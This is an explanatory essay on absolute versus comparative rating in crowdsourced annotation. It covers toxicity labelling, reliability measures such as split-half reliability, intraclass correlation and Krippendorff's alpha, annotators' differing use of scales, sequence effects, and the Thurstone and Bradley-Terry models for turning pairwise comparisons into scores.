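# Relative and absolute rating scales in crowdsourced annotation, and how to record uncertainty in scalar judgments

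## What are absolute and relative ratings, and what counts as consistency?

Data annotation means labelling raw data, such as texts or images, to train or test AI systems. Many labels record a degree, such as how positive a review sounds or how offensive a remark is. Organisations often collect these labels by crowdsourcing, paying large numbers of people, mostly without special training, to do short tasks on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. In an absolute rating, the annotator judges one item against a scale, say from 1 to 7. In a relative judgment, or comparison, the annotator judges an item against other items, for instance by choosing the more offensive of two remarks. Both methods can produce a scalar annotation, a label that places the item on a numerical scale.

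A typical task of this kind is rating how toxic online comments are. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) defines toxic language as language so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Much of the research uses the archive of Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017 and released about two million comments. For most comments, up to ten annotators chose among "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", according to *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023). A comment's score is the share of annotators who gave it a positive label, as *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) explains. A score of 0.6 therefore means that six in ten annotators chose "toxic" or "very toxic". Because the score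 counts annotators rather than measuring how toxic they found the comment, a comment that everyone rates "toxic" gets the same score as one that everyone rates "very toxic".

AI developers use labels like these in several ways. They train classifiers on them, such as the Perspective API, a public tool that predicts how toxic a text is. According to *Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021), human toxicity ratings also help developers catch harmful text written by language models. Developers use graded judgments of a chatbot's answers to train reward models, which score answers during training and so steer the chatbot towards answers that people rate highly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained reward models on both absolute ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Human labels are also the standard against which developers evaluate models. Norman,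 Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as automatic judges of other models' outputs. One of their three benchmarks consisted of 2,391 comparisons with verdicts from human experts.

### The formats

*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes three common formats for absolute rating. On an ordinal scale, often called a Likert scale, the annotator picks one of several ordered labels. With a slider, the annotator drags a handle along a line that usually runs from 0 to 100. The handle's starting point can bias answers towards it. A visual analogue scale avoids this by showing a blank line for the annotator to click on.

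The simplest comparison is the pairwise choice, in which the annotator sees two comments and picks the more toxic one. The number of pairs grows quickly, because *n* items form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Comparing the ten paintings in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) required 45 choices from each worker, and comparing 6,000 comments would require about 18 million for a single pass. In a ranking, the annotator puts several items in order at once. In best-worst scaling, the annotator sees a small set, usually of four, and picks only the highest and the lowest item. If A is the most toxic of four comments and D the least, those two picks determine the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only B and C uncompared. *Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) used this format to place 6,000 Reddit comments on a scale from maximally supportive to maximally offensive, and converted the picks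 into scores with a simple count.

### One item or several, an order or an amount

Writers on the subject often run two distinctions together. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, for example, call directly entered scores "cardinal" and comparisons "ordinal". In practice the terms do tend to line up that way. But how many items the annotator judges is one matter, and whether the answer is an order or an amount is another. Ordinal data give only an order, while cardinal data also say how far apart the items are. All four combinations exist:

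| | The answer is an order | The answer is an amount |
|---|---|---|
| **One item** | A label from "not toxic" to "very toxic" | A position on a slider from 0 to 100 |
| **Several items** | The more toxic of two comments; a ranking; a best-worst choice | "How much more toxic is A than B?"; several comments side by side, each with its own score |

The top left cell causes the most confusion, because the labels usually come with numbers attached. In *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018) draw on the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 classification of measurements by what their numbers can express. On a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", the steps may not be equally wide, and two items with the same label may not be equally likely. The same holds for toxicity ratings. Averaging such ratings only makes sense if the steps are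 equal, but researchers usually average them anyway, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) observe in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*.

The bottom right cell, comparisons that yield an amount, is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues showed annotators two answers to the same prompt and offered six grades of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" through "slightly better" to "Response 2 is much better", plus an option for rejecting both. The amounts are rough, because "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are ordered labels, which the researchers coded as 1, 2 and 3 and then averaged. Sakaguchi and Van Durme had annotators look at five items together and score each one. Shah and colleagues also analyse a "paired linear" model, in which each comparison gives the size of the difference between two items, plus noise.

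Annotators can give a number without having a specific amount in mind. Sakaguchi and Van Durme ask readers to imagine placing a tweet on a political spectrum from 1 to 100, a task for which few people already have a scale in mind. Similarly, someone who rates one comment's toxicity at 80 and another's at 40 on a slider doesn't necessarily think the first is twice as toxic.

### Two annotators and three comments

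Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same three comments from 1 (not toxic) to 7 (extremely toxic). Ana gives them 2, 4 and 6, and Ben gives them 5, 6 and 7. They rank the comments in the same order, so if they were shown any two of them, they would pick the same one as more toxic. But they give no comment the same score, and their scores for the mildest one differ by three points. A platform that hides everything rated 5 or higher would hide one comment based on Ana's ratings and all three based on Ben's.

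Two explanations fit these numbers. Ben may have had the same impressions as Ana but converted them into numbers differently, which is a difference in scale use. Han and colleagues give the example of one reviewer who awards five stars to any product that is not bad and another who reserves them for products that exceed expectations. Or Ben may think all three comments are worse than Ana does. We can't tell which explanation is correct from the ratings alone. Comparisons would remove the mismatch in either case, so they would lose real information if the second explanation is correct.

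### Consistency between people and over time

Consistency between annotators is how often different people give the same item the same label, and consistency within one annotator is how often the same person gives an item the same label on two occasions. Researchers routinely measure consistency between annotators but hardly ever measure it within one. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found only 56 papers that report consistency within annotators, among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

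They then ran their own small test, in which 16 crowdworkers labelled the same texts twice, two weeks apart. On whether a text was offensive, workers repeated their own label 74% of the time and matched one another 68% of the time. Choosing between the two labels at random would give 50%. The researchers had deliberately picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so ordinary comments would probably yield higher figures. Workers disagreed with one another about 32% of the time and with their own earlier labels about 26% of the time, so most of the apparent disagreement between people here could come from individual workers being inconsistent.

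An annotator's ratings have more room to drift on a finer scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowdworkers rate 180 words and phrases for positive or negative feeling on a nine-point scale, then rate them again a few minutes to a few days later. The second rating differed from the first in 37% of cases, by 1.27 points on average, and changes were more frequent when more time had passed between ratings.

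Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two kinds of consistency together would show why labels vary, but their experiment did not support this. The idea is plausible, since people who are consistent with themselves but differ from one another presumably hold different views, whereas low consistency of both kinds suggests unclear items or careless work. In the experiment, experts sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. The groups did not differ significantly in either kind of consistency, and the experts often disagreed about the sorting.

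### How researchers measure reliability

The percentage of matching labels is a crude measure of consistency because some matches happen by chance and a small disagreement counts the same as a large one. Three other measures are common for scalar annotation, and they are used to answer different questions.

Split-half reliability measures the consistency of the final scores rather than of individual answers. The researcher randomly divides the annotations into two halves, computes a score for every item from each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. The researcher repeats this with new random splits, often 100 times, and averages the correlations. A value near 1 means that another crowd of the same kind, half the size, would probably produce similar scores or rankings. Hada and colleagues report 0.88 for their Reddit comments. They argue that ordinary agreement measures do not suit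 best-worst choices, because when two comments are almost equally offensive, annotators should split between them, and that split gives the comments similar scores.

Split-half reliability can be high even when individual annotators are inconsistent. In the study where 37% of repeated ratings changed, the rating scale still reached a split-half reliability of 0.95 once each half had ten ratings per term, because averaging cancels much of the inconsistency.

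The intraclass correlation is, roughly, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between annotators and noise. It is 1 when all the variation comes from the items and 0 when the ratings carry no information about which item is higher. Han and colleagues collected ten slider ratings for each of 100 product reviews and found an intraclass correlation of 0.74 for a single rating and 0.96 for the mean of ten, so a reader needs to know which of the two a paper is reporting. The value also depends on which version of the measure is used. Ben's ratings average two points higher than Ana's, and a version that ignores this offset gives 0.80, which is below 1 because Ben also rates the comments within a narrower range. A version that treats the offset as error gives 0.32.

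Krippendorff's alpha sets the disagreement that the researcher observes, *D*ₒ, against the disagreement to be expected if chance had dealt out the same ratings, *D*ₑ:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means annotators disagree more than they would by chance. The measure works for any number of annotators, and researchers can weight large gaps more heavily than small ones. For Ana and Ben the squared gaps are 9, 4 and 1, an average of 4.67. The average squared gap among all possible pairs of their six ratings is 6.4, so alpha is 1 − 4.67/6.4, or about 0.27. The correlation between their ratings is a perfect 1, because correlation ignores Ben's higher level and narrower range. A claim of "high reliability" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

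Agreement figures also depend on which annotations are included. Wang and colleagues used a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between pairs of annotators, corrects for chance and penalises larger gaps more heavily. Kappa was 0.49 on their raw preference grades. It rose to 0.84 when they kept only the three most similar grades for each pair of answers and dropped the pairs on which those three were still far apart. Removing the pairs whose average grade rounded to zero brought it to 0.88. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 for a larger successor dataset after a similar filter. These higher figures describe only the data that was kept, so 0.49 is the better guide to how far people agreed when they did the task. Filtering may well be a sensible way to prepare training data, though, since a model learns little from contradictory labels.

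### Reliable labels can still be wrong

A measurement is reliable if it can be repeated and valid if it is correct. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They concluded that the field habitually treats agreement as a sign of both reliability and validity. But annotators can also agree closely because they all misunderstand the concept in the same way, or fill the gap in a vague instruction with the same assumption. Several of the interviewees knew this. Most still computed agreement between annotators, and some felt that outsiders would not accept their labels without a high figure.

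Automatic judges can be highly consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues found that two language models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each gave almost the same verdicts whenever they judged the same pairs of answers, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95. Both also favoured answers because of their position. Every pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, but Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Test-retest reliability doesn't detect this bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would score a perfect 1. High reliability was also close to guaranteed, because the researchers ran all the models at a setting that removes most randomness from the output.

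The error can be harder to see in toxicity ratings, because a whole pool of annotators may share it. Earlier research reviewed by Goyal and colleagues found that the Perspective API was more likely to predict high toxicity for comments in African American English than for others. Annotators who do not know the dialect could agree almost unanimously that a friendly remark in it is toxic, and every measure above would be high. Goyal and colleagues had the same comments labeled by three pools of American annotators, made up of people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and people who identify as neither. The choice of pool had a statistically significant effect on the labels where identity was at issue. Which pool's labels are valid depends on what "toxic" is supposed to mean and for whom, which reliability coefficients do not measure. Switching to comparisons would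 not help either, because annotators who misread the friendly remark would be just as unanimous in ranking it as more toxic than milder comments.

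## Why do people often compare more consistently than they score?

Ana and Ben put their three comments in the same order without agreeing on a single score. A simple model shows how that can happen. Let *w*ⱼ be the latent score of comment *j*, meaning the unobserved level of toxicity behind the ratings, and let annotator *i* turn it into a rating like this:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*w*ⱼ + noise

Here *a* is the annotator's general level and *b* is how widely the annotator spreads the ratings. If we treat Ana's ratings of 2, 4 and 6 as the latent scores, her *a* is 0 and her *b* is 1. Ben's *a* is then 4 and his *b* is 0.5, which gives his ratings of 5, 6 and 7.

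Now let one annotator judge two comments, *j* and *k*. Subtracting one rating from the other gives

*y*ᵢⱼ − *y*ᵢₖ = *b*ᵢ(*w*ⱼ − *w*ₖ) + noise

The general level *a* cancels out of the difference. As long as *b* is positive, the more toxic comment ranks higher, apart from noise. A negative *b* would mean that the annotator had read the scale backwards.

The argument also holds when an annotator's scale use doesn't follow a straight line. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) allow it to be any strictly increasing function, so the spacing between scores can be uneven, but a higher item always gets a higher score.

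Even experts use rating scales very differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in Chinese painting rate works from 1 to 5 and later compare pairs of the same works. The experts could look at reference paintings for the score levels while rating, but their average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may come from the paintings, since each expert judged only one of three genres.

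Differences in how people use a rating scale may not fully explain why they compare more consistently than they score. Zhao and colleagues tested this by converting experts' ratings into comparisons, recording which painting in each pair an expert had rated higher. Agreement between experts, corrected for chance, was 0.306 for these converted ratings and 0.373 for direct comparisons. The coarse scale probably accounts for part of the gap, because two paintings with the same score become a tie even if the expert sees a difference. The experts also made all their comparisons after all their ratings, so they knew the paintings better by then. But Shah and colleagues ran the same kind of conversion on other tasks and concluded that people do not compare two items by first scoring each one.

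### Why standardising the scores is only a partial repair

Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting each annotator's mean from their ratings and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives "z-scores". *QoNext* (2025), a study of how people experience the output of AI models, did this to 15,768 ratings to remove differences in scale use. The method removes the difference between Ana and Ben entirely. Her ratings have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and his have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, so both sets become −1, 0 and 1.

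Standardising works here because Ana and Ben rated the same comments. Suppose a third annotator, Cleo, uses the scale exactly as Ana does but receives a nastier batch, which she rates 5, 6 and 7. Standardising turns these into −1, 0 and 1 as well, so Cleo's 5 now ranks below Ana's 4 when it should rank above it. Cleo's scores are the same as Ben's, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether an annotator scores high or the batch is bad. Like comparison, standardising would erase any real difference of opinion between Ana and Ben.

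Random assignment makes batches similar on average, but only large batches give a reliable mean and spread. These are hard to estimate in academic peer review, where each reviewer scores only a few papers. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a programme chair of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful". *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) reports that a correction can reduce error considerably, even with three papers per reviewer. However, that result comes from simulated reviewers who all followed the straight-line model, so I would give more weight to Langford's experience with real reviewers.

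Real annotators may not use a scale linearly. In an example from Wang and Shah, one reviewer's 0.2 means the same as another's 0.1, but the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. No single shift and stretch can align these two reviewers, because it would turn every 0.1 step by the first into a 0.8 step by the second, and the scale ends at 1. *ReasonEdit* (2026), a project on judging edited images, rejected z-scores as "not ideal" and replaced each rating with its percentile among that annotator's own ratings. Percentiles keep only the order of the ratings, so they work however unevenly an annotator spaces the scale, provided that higher ratings always mean more. They don't help with Cleo, whose mildest comment would still get the lowest percentile.

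Annotators can also change how they use a scale as they work. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 44,550 judgments of tweets that 908 people had labelled in batches of 50. The tweets were in random order, so the share of hateful ones should have been about the same throughout. Yet annotators were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Fatigue or boredom may be the reason, but the data could not confirm this. The effect is small, though many annotators label far more than 50 items.

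Drift matters for the subtraction above because *a* cancels only if it is the same for both comments. An annotator who compares two comments side by side judges them at the same moment. If the annotator rates them an hour apart, the difference between the ratings also includes any change in *a* over that hour. This could be one reason direct comparisons agree better than ratings that a researcher later converts into comparisons.

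### Scoring from memory

A rating task shows one item, but the annotator still has to place it relative to others. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that on a scale of positive feeling, "good" can't score lower than "okay" or higher than "great". When the scale has no agreed meaning, the annotator has to remember how they scored earlier items, and Chen and colleagues note that these memories are unreliable.

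Psychologists have studied a simple version of this problem, called absolute identification, since the 1950s. A listener hears one tone at a time from a fixed set and names its number. In experiments that Miller (1956) reviews in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, listeners never confused two or three tones that differed in pitch, but with five or more they often made mistakes. However many tones there were, the answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information, which is enough to distinguish about six equally likely tones (2^2.5 ≈ 6). Other qualities, such as loudness, saltiness and the size of squares, gave similar limits, with an average of about 6.5 categories.

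People did best at judging the position of a pointer on a line, where they could distinguish 10 to 15 places. Letting them answer with any number from 0 to 100 didn't improve on this. An annotator using a slider with 101 positions therefore probably doesn't distinguish 101 levels. Miller thought the results for pitch supported the habit of using seven-point scales.

People hit this limit even though they can hear the differences between the tones. They seem to lack a stable internal scale to place each tone on. People who can tell apart five high tones, and five low tones in a separate series, cannot do so when all ten are in one series. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) review further evidence in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*. Listeners can tell two neighbouring tones apart almost perfectly when those are the only two in the experiment, but confuse the same two within a larger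 set. Spacing the tones more widely barely helps once people can distinguish neighbours.

Stewart and colleagues go further and argue that people do this task without any lasting memory of absolute magnitudes. In their model, a listener judges how far the current tone is from the previous one and adds that difference to the previous correct answer. An absolute judgment would then be a comparison with the previous tone. The model accounts for why answers are biased towards the previous item and, more weakly, away from earlier ones. It also fits the finding that people identify a tone more accurately when it is close to the one before.

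This stronger claim is disputed. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, object that the model does not predict how long people take to answer. They also found that accuracy rises after large jumps between items, which the model could reproduce only by fitting other effects less well. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict this rise when fitted to the answers trial by trial, though it underestimates how large the rise is. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* later reported two experiments, which its subtitle describes as evidence against the model.

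For annotation, the effect of recent items on people's answers matters more than which side is right. Stewart and colleagues know of no absolute identification experiment without strong sequence effects. Tones are much simpler than comments, and listeners in these experiments, unlike annotators, are usually told the correct answer after each trial. Miller also applies his number only to judgments along one dimension, since people easily recognise hundreds of faces, which differ in many ways at once. Comments differ in many ways too, but annotators rating toxicity place them on a single dimension, so a similar limit is plausible.

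Crowdsourced ratings show sequence effects. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) examined ratings of machine translations on a 100-point slider, after standardising each worker's scores. Translations that followed a poor one scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those that followed a good one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the difference only to 0.12, because all the workers had seen the sentences in the same order. Among the more reliable workers, the influence of the previous score fell by about two thirds between the first and last third of a 100-sentence session, which suggests that these workers were working out their scale as they went along.

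Earlier items can also push scores in the opposite direction. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. Mathur and colleagues recommend showing items to each worker in a separate random order. The previous item then affects each worker's score differently, and averaging can reduce the error, although it doesn't make any single rating more accurate.

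Not knowing which items are still to come may also explain why some annotators favour one part of the scale, often the middle. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) describes a task in which workers saw five or ten circles one at a time, judged which tenth of the set each belonged to by size, and could not change earlier answers. A worker has nothing to compare the first circle with, so the middle is a sensible guess. Similarly, an annotator who gives an early comment the top score has no higher score left for a worse one. Comparison avoids this difficulty because both items are on the screen and the annotator doesn't have to save scores for later ones.

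### Where "smiling" begins

Yes-or-no labels raise a similar problem. Parikh and Grauman (2011) show a photograph of the actor Hugh Laurie in which it is unclear whether he is smiling, and they expect people to label it inconsistently. It is much easier to say that he is smiling more than the person in one photograph and less than the person in another.

*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) models each annotator as perceiving some strength of toxicity in a comment and calling the comment toxic if that strength exceeds a personal threshold. Suppose two people perceive three comments at strengths 2, 4 and 6, and one has a threshold of 3 and the other of 5. They disagree about the middle comment even though they perceive all three identically. A comparison uses no threshold, so they would agree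 on every pair. The same reasoning applies to rating scales with labelled steps, because a seven-point scale has six boundaries and people can place each of them differently.

*Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset of sarcasm in Yoruba, seems to show annotators applying different thresholds. Its three annotators labelled 41%, 46% and 31% of the texts as sarcastic, and afterwards turned out to have noticed the same signs of sarcasm but required different amounts of evidence. Thresholds can't fully explain the disagreement, though. If the first two annotators had differed only in threshold, the one with the lower threshold would have labelled as sarcastic every text the other did, plus some more. Instead, one labelled 13 texts as sarcastic that the other didn't, and the other labelled 14 that the first didn't. Those nearly equal counts are also hard to reconcile with the gap between 41% and 46%.

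In simulations by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, scores based on comparisons recovered the intended labels better than majority votes did under most conditions where the task was subjective. This is weaker evidence than an experiment with people, because the simulation was designed so that annotators had different thresholds and comparisons didn't depend on them.

### What comparison does not cure

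The noise in the second equation does not cancel, and it matters most when two items are almost equal. Narimanzadeh and colleagues assume a minimum difference below which an annotator can't compare reliably. The painting experts saw some pairs twice and repeated their verdict between 78% and 93% of the time, depending on the expert. High agreement on comparisons may therefore just mean that the pairs were easy. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged which of two captions fitted its image better, and they agreed with one another 95% of the time. The paper attributes this partly to large differences in quality within many of the pairs.

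Allowing ties spares annotators from guessing but brings back a personal threshold, since each annotator has to decide how close two items must be to count as tied. Among the painting experts, the share of ties ranged from none to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group.

Comparing items also doesn't remove disagreement between annotators who care about different things. If one comment is full of swearing but friendly and another is polite but contemptuous, the choice between them depends on how much weight the annotator gives to swearing. Two annotators who weigh it differently may each be consistent and still disagree every time. Zhao and colleagues asked about brushwork, colour, composition and mood separately, as well as overall quality, because one expert might judge overall quality mainly by technique and another by mood.

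Comparisons can contradict one another in a way that one set of scores cannot. An annotator may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pair. Random choices without ties would produce such a circle in a quarter of all triples, but the painting experts' choices did so in only 0.1% to 4.5%. Circles can also appear in a group whose members are all consistent. If three people rank the items A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

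The order of presentation matters for comparisons too. The painting experts chose the painting labelled A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. They may have preferred one side of the screen, or the better painting may have been labelled A more often. Showing each pair in both orders, or randomising the sides, distinguishes these explanations.

Earlier pairs can also influence later ones. In one task that Mathur and colleagues studied, workers judged which of two events in a text happened first. After excluding workers who gave the same answer throughout, they found that the rest were less likely to give an answer they had just given for the previous pair. These workers may have expected the answers to alternate, as gamblers expect red after a run of black.

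Comparison also doesn't remove biases that all annotators share, as with the friendly remark in an unfamiliar dialect. Everyone perceives *w*ⱼ + *c*ⱼ instead of *w*ⱼ, where *c*ⱼ is the extra toxicity they wrongly see in comment *j*. Subtracting one comment from another removes *a* but leaves *c*ⱼ − *c*ₖ, which is zero only if the bias affects both comments equally. In simulations by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, majority voting tended to amplify such a bias, while comparison was less prone to amplify it but did not remove it. Clearer instructions, such as telling annotators to ignore who wrote a comment, may help, but people often can't set such associations aside even when asked.

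## How are comparisons turned into scores?

A single comparison shows only which item ranks higher, but many comparisons can also show how far apart the items are, because people don't always make the same choice. Suppose annotators pick comment A as more toxic than B 95% of the time, but pick B over C only 55% of the time. A statistical model can then place A far above B and B just above C. If everyone always made the same choices, the comparisons would show the order but not the distances.

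### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. In his model, an item doesn't make the same impression every time someone looks at it. The impressions vary around a typical value, following a normal distribution (a bell curve). Someone who compares two items picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. The distance between the items is

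*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x*₁₂ √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*rσ*₁*σ*₂)

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the items' latent scores, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the standard deviations of the impressions they make, which Thurstone called "discriminal dispersions". The correlation between the two impressions is *r*. They might be correlated if, for example, a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both items. *x*₁₂ is the share of the votes that item 1 won, converted into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A share of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 20% gives −0.84.

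This equation has too many unknowns to be practical, so Thurstone described five cases, most of which add simplifying assumptions. The simplest is Case V, which sets *r* to zero and makes all the dispersions equal. With that common dispersion as the unit of measurement, the equation becomes

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = √2 *x*₁₂ ≈ 1.41 *x*₁₂

Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling". He expected a version that allows moderate differences in dispersion to be more useful.

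He also derived the law for one person who judges the same pair many times, but in crowdsourcing many people usually judge each pair once. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), Case V combines the differences between people and the inconsistency within each person in a single noise term. A 70% share for A could therefore mean that each person picks A 70% of the time, or that 70% of people always pick A.

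### The Bradley-Terry-Luce model

The other standard model is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, often called just Bradley-Terry. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Every item *i* has a positive strength *γ*ᵢ, and its latent score *w*ᵢ is the natural logarithm of that strength. The probability that annotators pick *i* over *j* is

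P(*i* beats *j*) = *γ*ᵢ / (*γ*ᵢ + *γ*ⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ))

The ratio of two items' strengths is the odds that the first beats the second, and the difference between their scores is the logarithm of those odds.

Suppose annotators pick A over B in 8 of 10 choices and B over C in 7 of 10. The odds are 8/2 = 4 and 7/3 ≈ 2.33, so the gaps in score are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and ln 2.33 ≈ 0.85. Nobody has compared A with C, but the gap between them is the sum of these two, about 2.23. That corresponds to odds of 9.33 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats C about 90% of the time. Case V gives 91% from the same votes.

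The two predictions are close because the models differ only in the shape of the noise. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat both as part of one family in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference between the scores divided by the amount of noise. The logistic curve in Bradley-Terry gives surprising results a higher probability than the normal curve does. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, write that researchers usually prefer the logistic curve because it fits real data better and is easier to compute.

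Now suppose annotators also compare A with C, and pick A only 6 times in 10. No set of scores fits all three results exactly. Researchers usually choose the scores that make the observed votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Here it gives a gap of 0.71 between A and B and 0.28 between B and C, which implies that A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 57% of the time and A beats C 73% of the time. Each figure is 13 percentage points away from the votes. Chance could explain a mismatch of this size with so few votes, but the same pattern in a larger dataset would show that the model is wrong. In the extreme case, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 7 times in 10. The model then gives all three comments the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

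R. Duncan Luce's name is part of the model because he derived it from the assumption that the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on what else is available. This assumption also extends the model to larger sets. With the strengths from the first example, someone choosing the most toxic of A, B and C would pick A with probability 9.33 / (9.33 + 2.33 + 1), or about 74%. The assumption can fail when some options are nearly identical. In the usual example, a traveller who is equally likely to take a car or a red bus is offered a blue bus as well. Luce's assumption implies that each option now has a one-third chance, but more plausibly the car would keep its one-half chance and the two buses would share the other half.

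### How little ten votes settle

The standard error of a gap between two directly compared items is approximately √(1/wins + 1/losses). For A's 8 wins and 2 losses against B, it is √(1/8 + 1/2) ≈ 0.79, more than half the size of the gap. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 2.94, so A's true share of choices could be anywhere from 46% to 95%. These ten votes therefore don't establish that A is more toxic than B. Halving the error takes four times as many votes, so 32 wins and 8 losses would give a standard error of 0.40.

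Estimates of the distance between two items are especially imprecise when the vote is lopsided. Thurstone warned that shares of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable as measures of distance. With 100 votes each, the first gives a gap of 4.60 with a standard error of 1.01, and the second a gap of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. If one more of the 100 votes in the first pair had gone to the losing item, the gap would be 3.89. Comparisons therefore provide more information about distance when the items are fairly close together.

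These formulas assume that the votes are independent. If one person cast five of the ten votes, the ten votes would provide less evidence than votes from ten different people.

When many pairs contribute to each score, researchers often estimate the error by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a new dataset at random from the votes, refit the model and see how much the scores move. *ProReviewer* (2026) did this 2,000 times in a comparison of AI systems that write peer reviews. Its scores use a scale like the one in chess, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one. On how easily readers could verify a review's claims, the top two systems scored 1158 (confidence interval 1055 to 1261) and 1149 (1102 to 1205). A nine-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, and the intervals overlap, so the comparison doesn't show which system is better.

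### What a gap measures

A large gap between two scores means that people reliably tell the items apart, even if the difference between them is small. For example, if two copies of a rude comment differ only by an extra mild insult, almost everyone would pick the one with the insult as more toxic. The model would then put a large gap between two comments that are almost equally toxic. Two comments that differ more could get a smaller gap if people find them hard to compare. To check whether the gaps match the size of the differences, researchers need an outside measure, such as how much people would pay for the better of two items.

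In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone shows that two pairs of items can have the same win rate but different gaps on the underlying scale when some items are harder to judge than others. In his example, judges' impressions of handwriting sample B vary one and a half times as much as their impressions of A, and their impressions of C vary one and a half times as much as those of B. B beats A in 71% of choices and C beats B in 71%, but the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. The larger gap doesn't produce a higher win rate because impressions of C vary more. Case V and Bradley-Terry would give two equal gaps because they assume that all items are equally hard to judge.

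The unit of measurement also depends on the annotators. If a careful crowd picks A over B 95% of the time and a careless one 80% of the time, the gap between the two scores is 2.94 for the first crowd and 1.39 for the second, although the comments are the same. Using Bradley-Terry in two separate projects therefore does not make their scores comparable.

A good statistical fit doesn't prove that the scores mean anything. In the documentation for his software, the psychologist William Revelle applies Thurstone's method to 100 random rankings and gets a nearly perfect fit. In random rankings, each item ranks above any other about half the time, and a model that places all the items at almost the same point reproduces those proportions very well.

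### No fixed zero, and sometimes no score

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions, so comparisons can't determine where zero is. Researchers have to choose it, usually by making the scores average zero or by fixing one item's score. *ProReviewer* similarly anchors its scores at 1000. A set of friendly comments and a set of vile ones, scored separately, could therefore receive identical scores, so a platform couldn't use those scores alone to decide which comments to hide.

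The comparisons must also link all the items together. If annotators compare friendly comments only with friendly ones and vile comments only with vile ones, the comparisons don't determine how far apart the two groups are. A single comparison between the groups links them, but not reliably.

Even linked comparisons may not give finite scores. If A beats B in all ten choices and there are no other comparisons, the model fits better the further apart it places them, so the estimated gap is infinite. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for finite scores, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. For every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. A unanimous vote for A over B therefore doesn't make the gap infinite if B has beaten C at least once and C has beaten A at least once.

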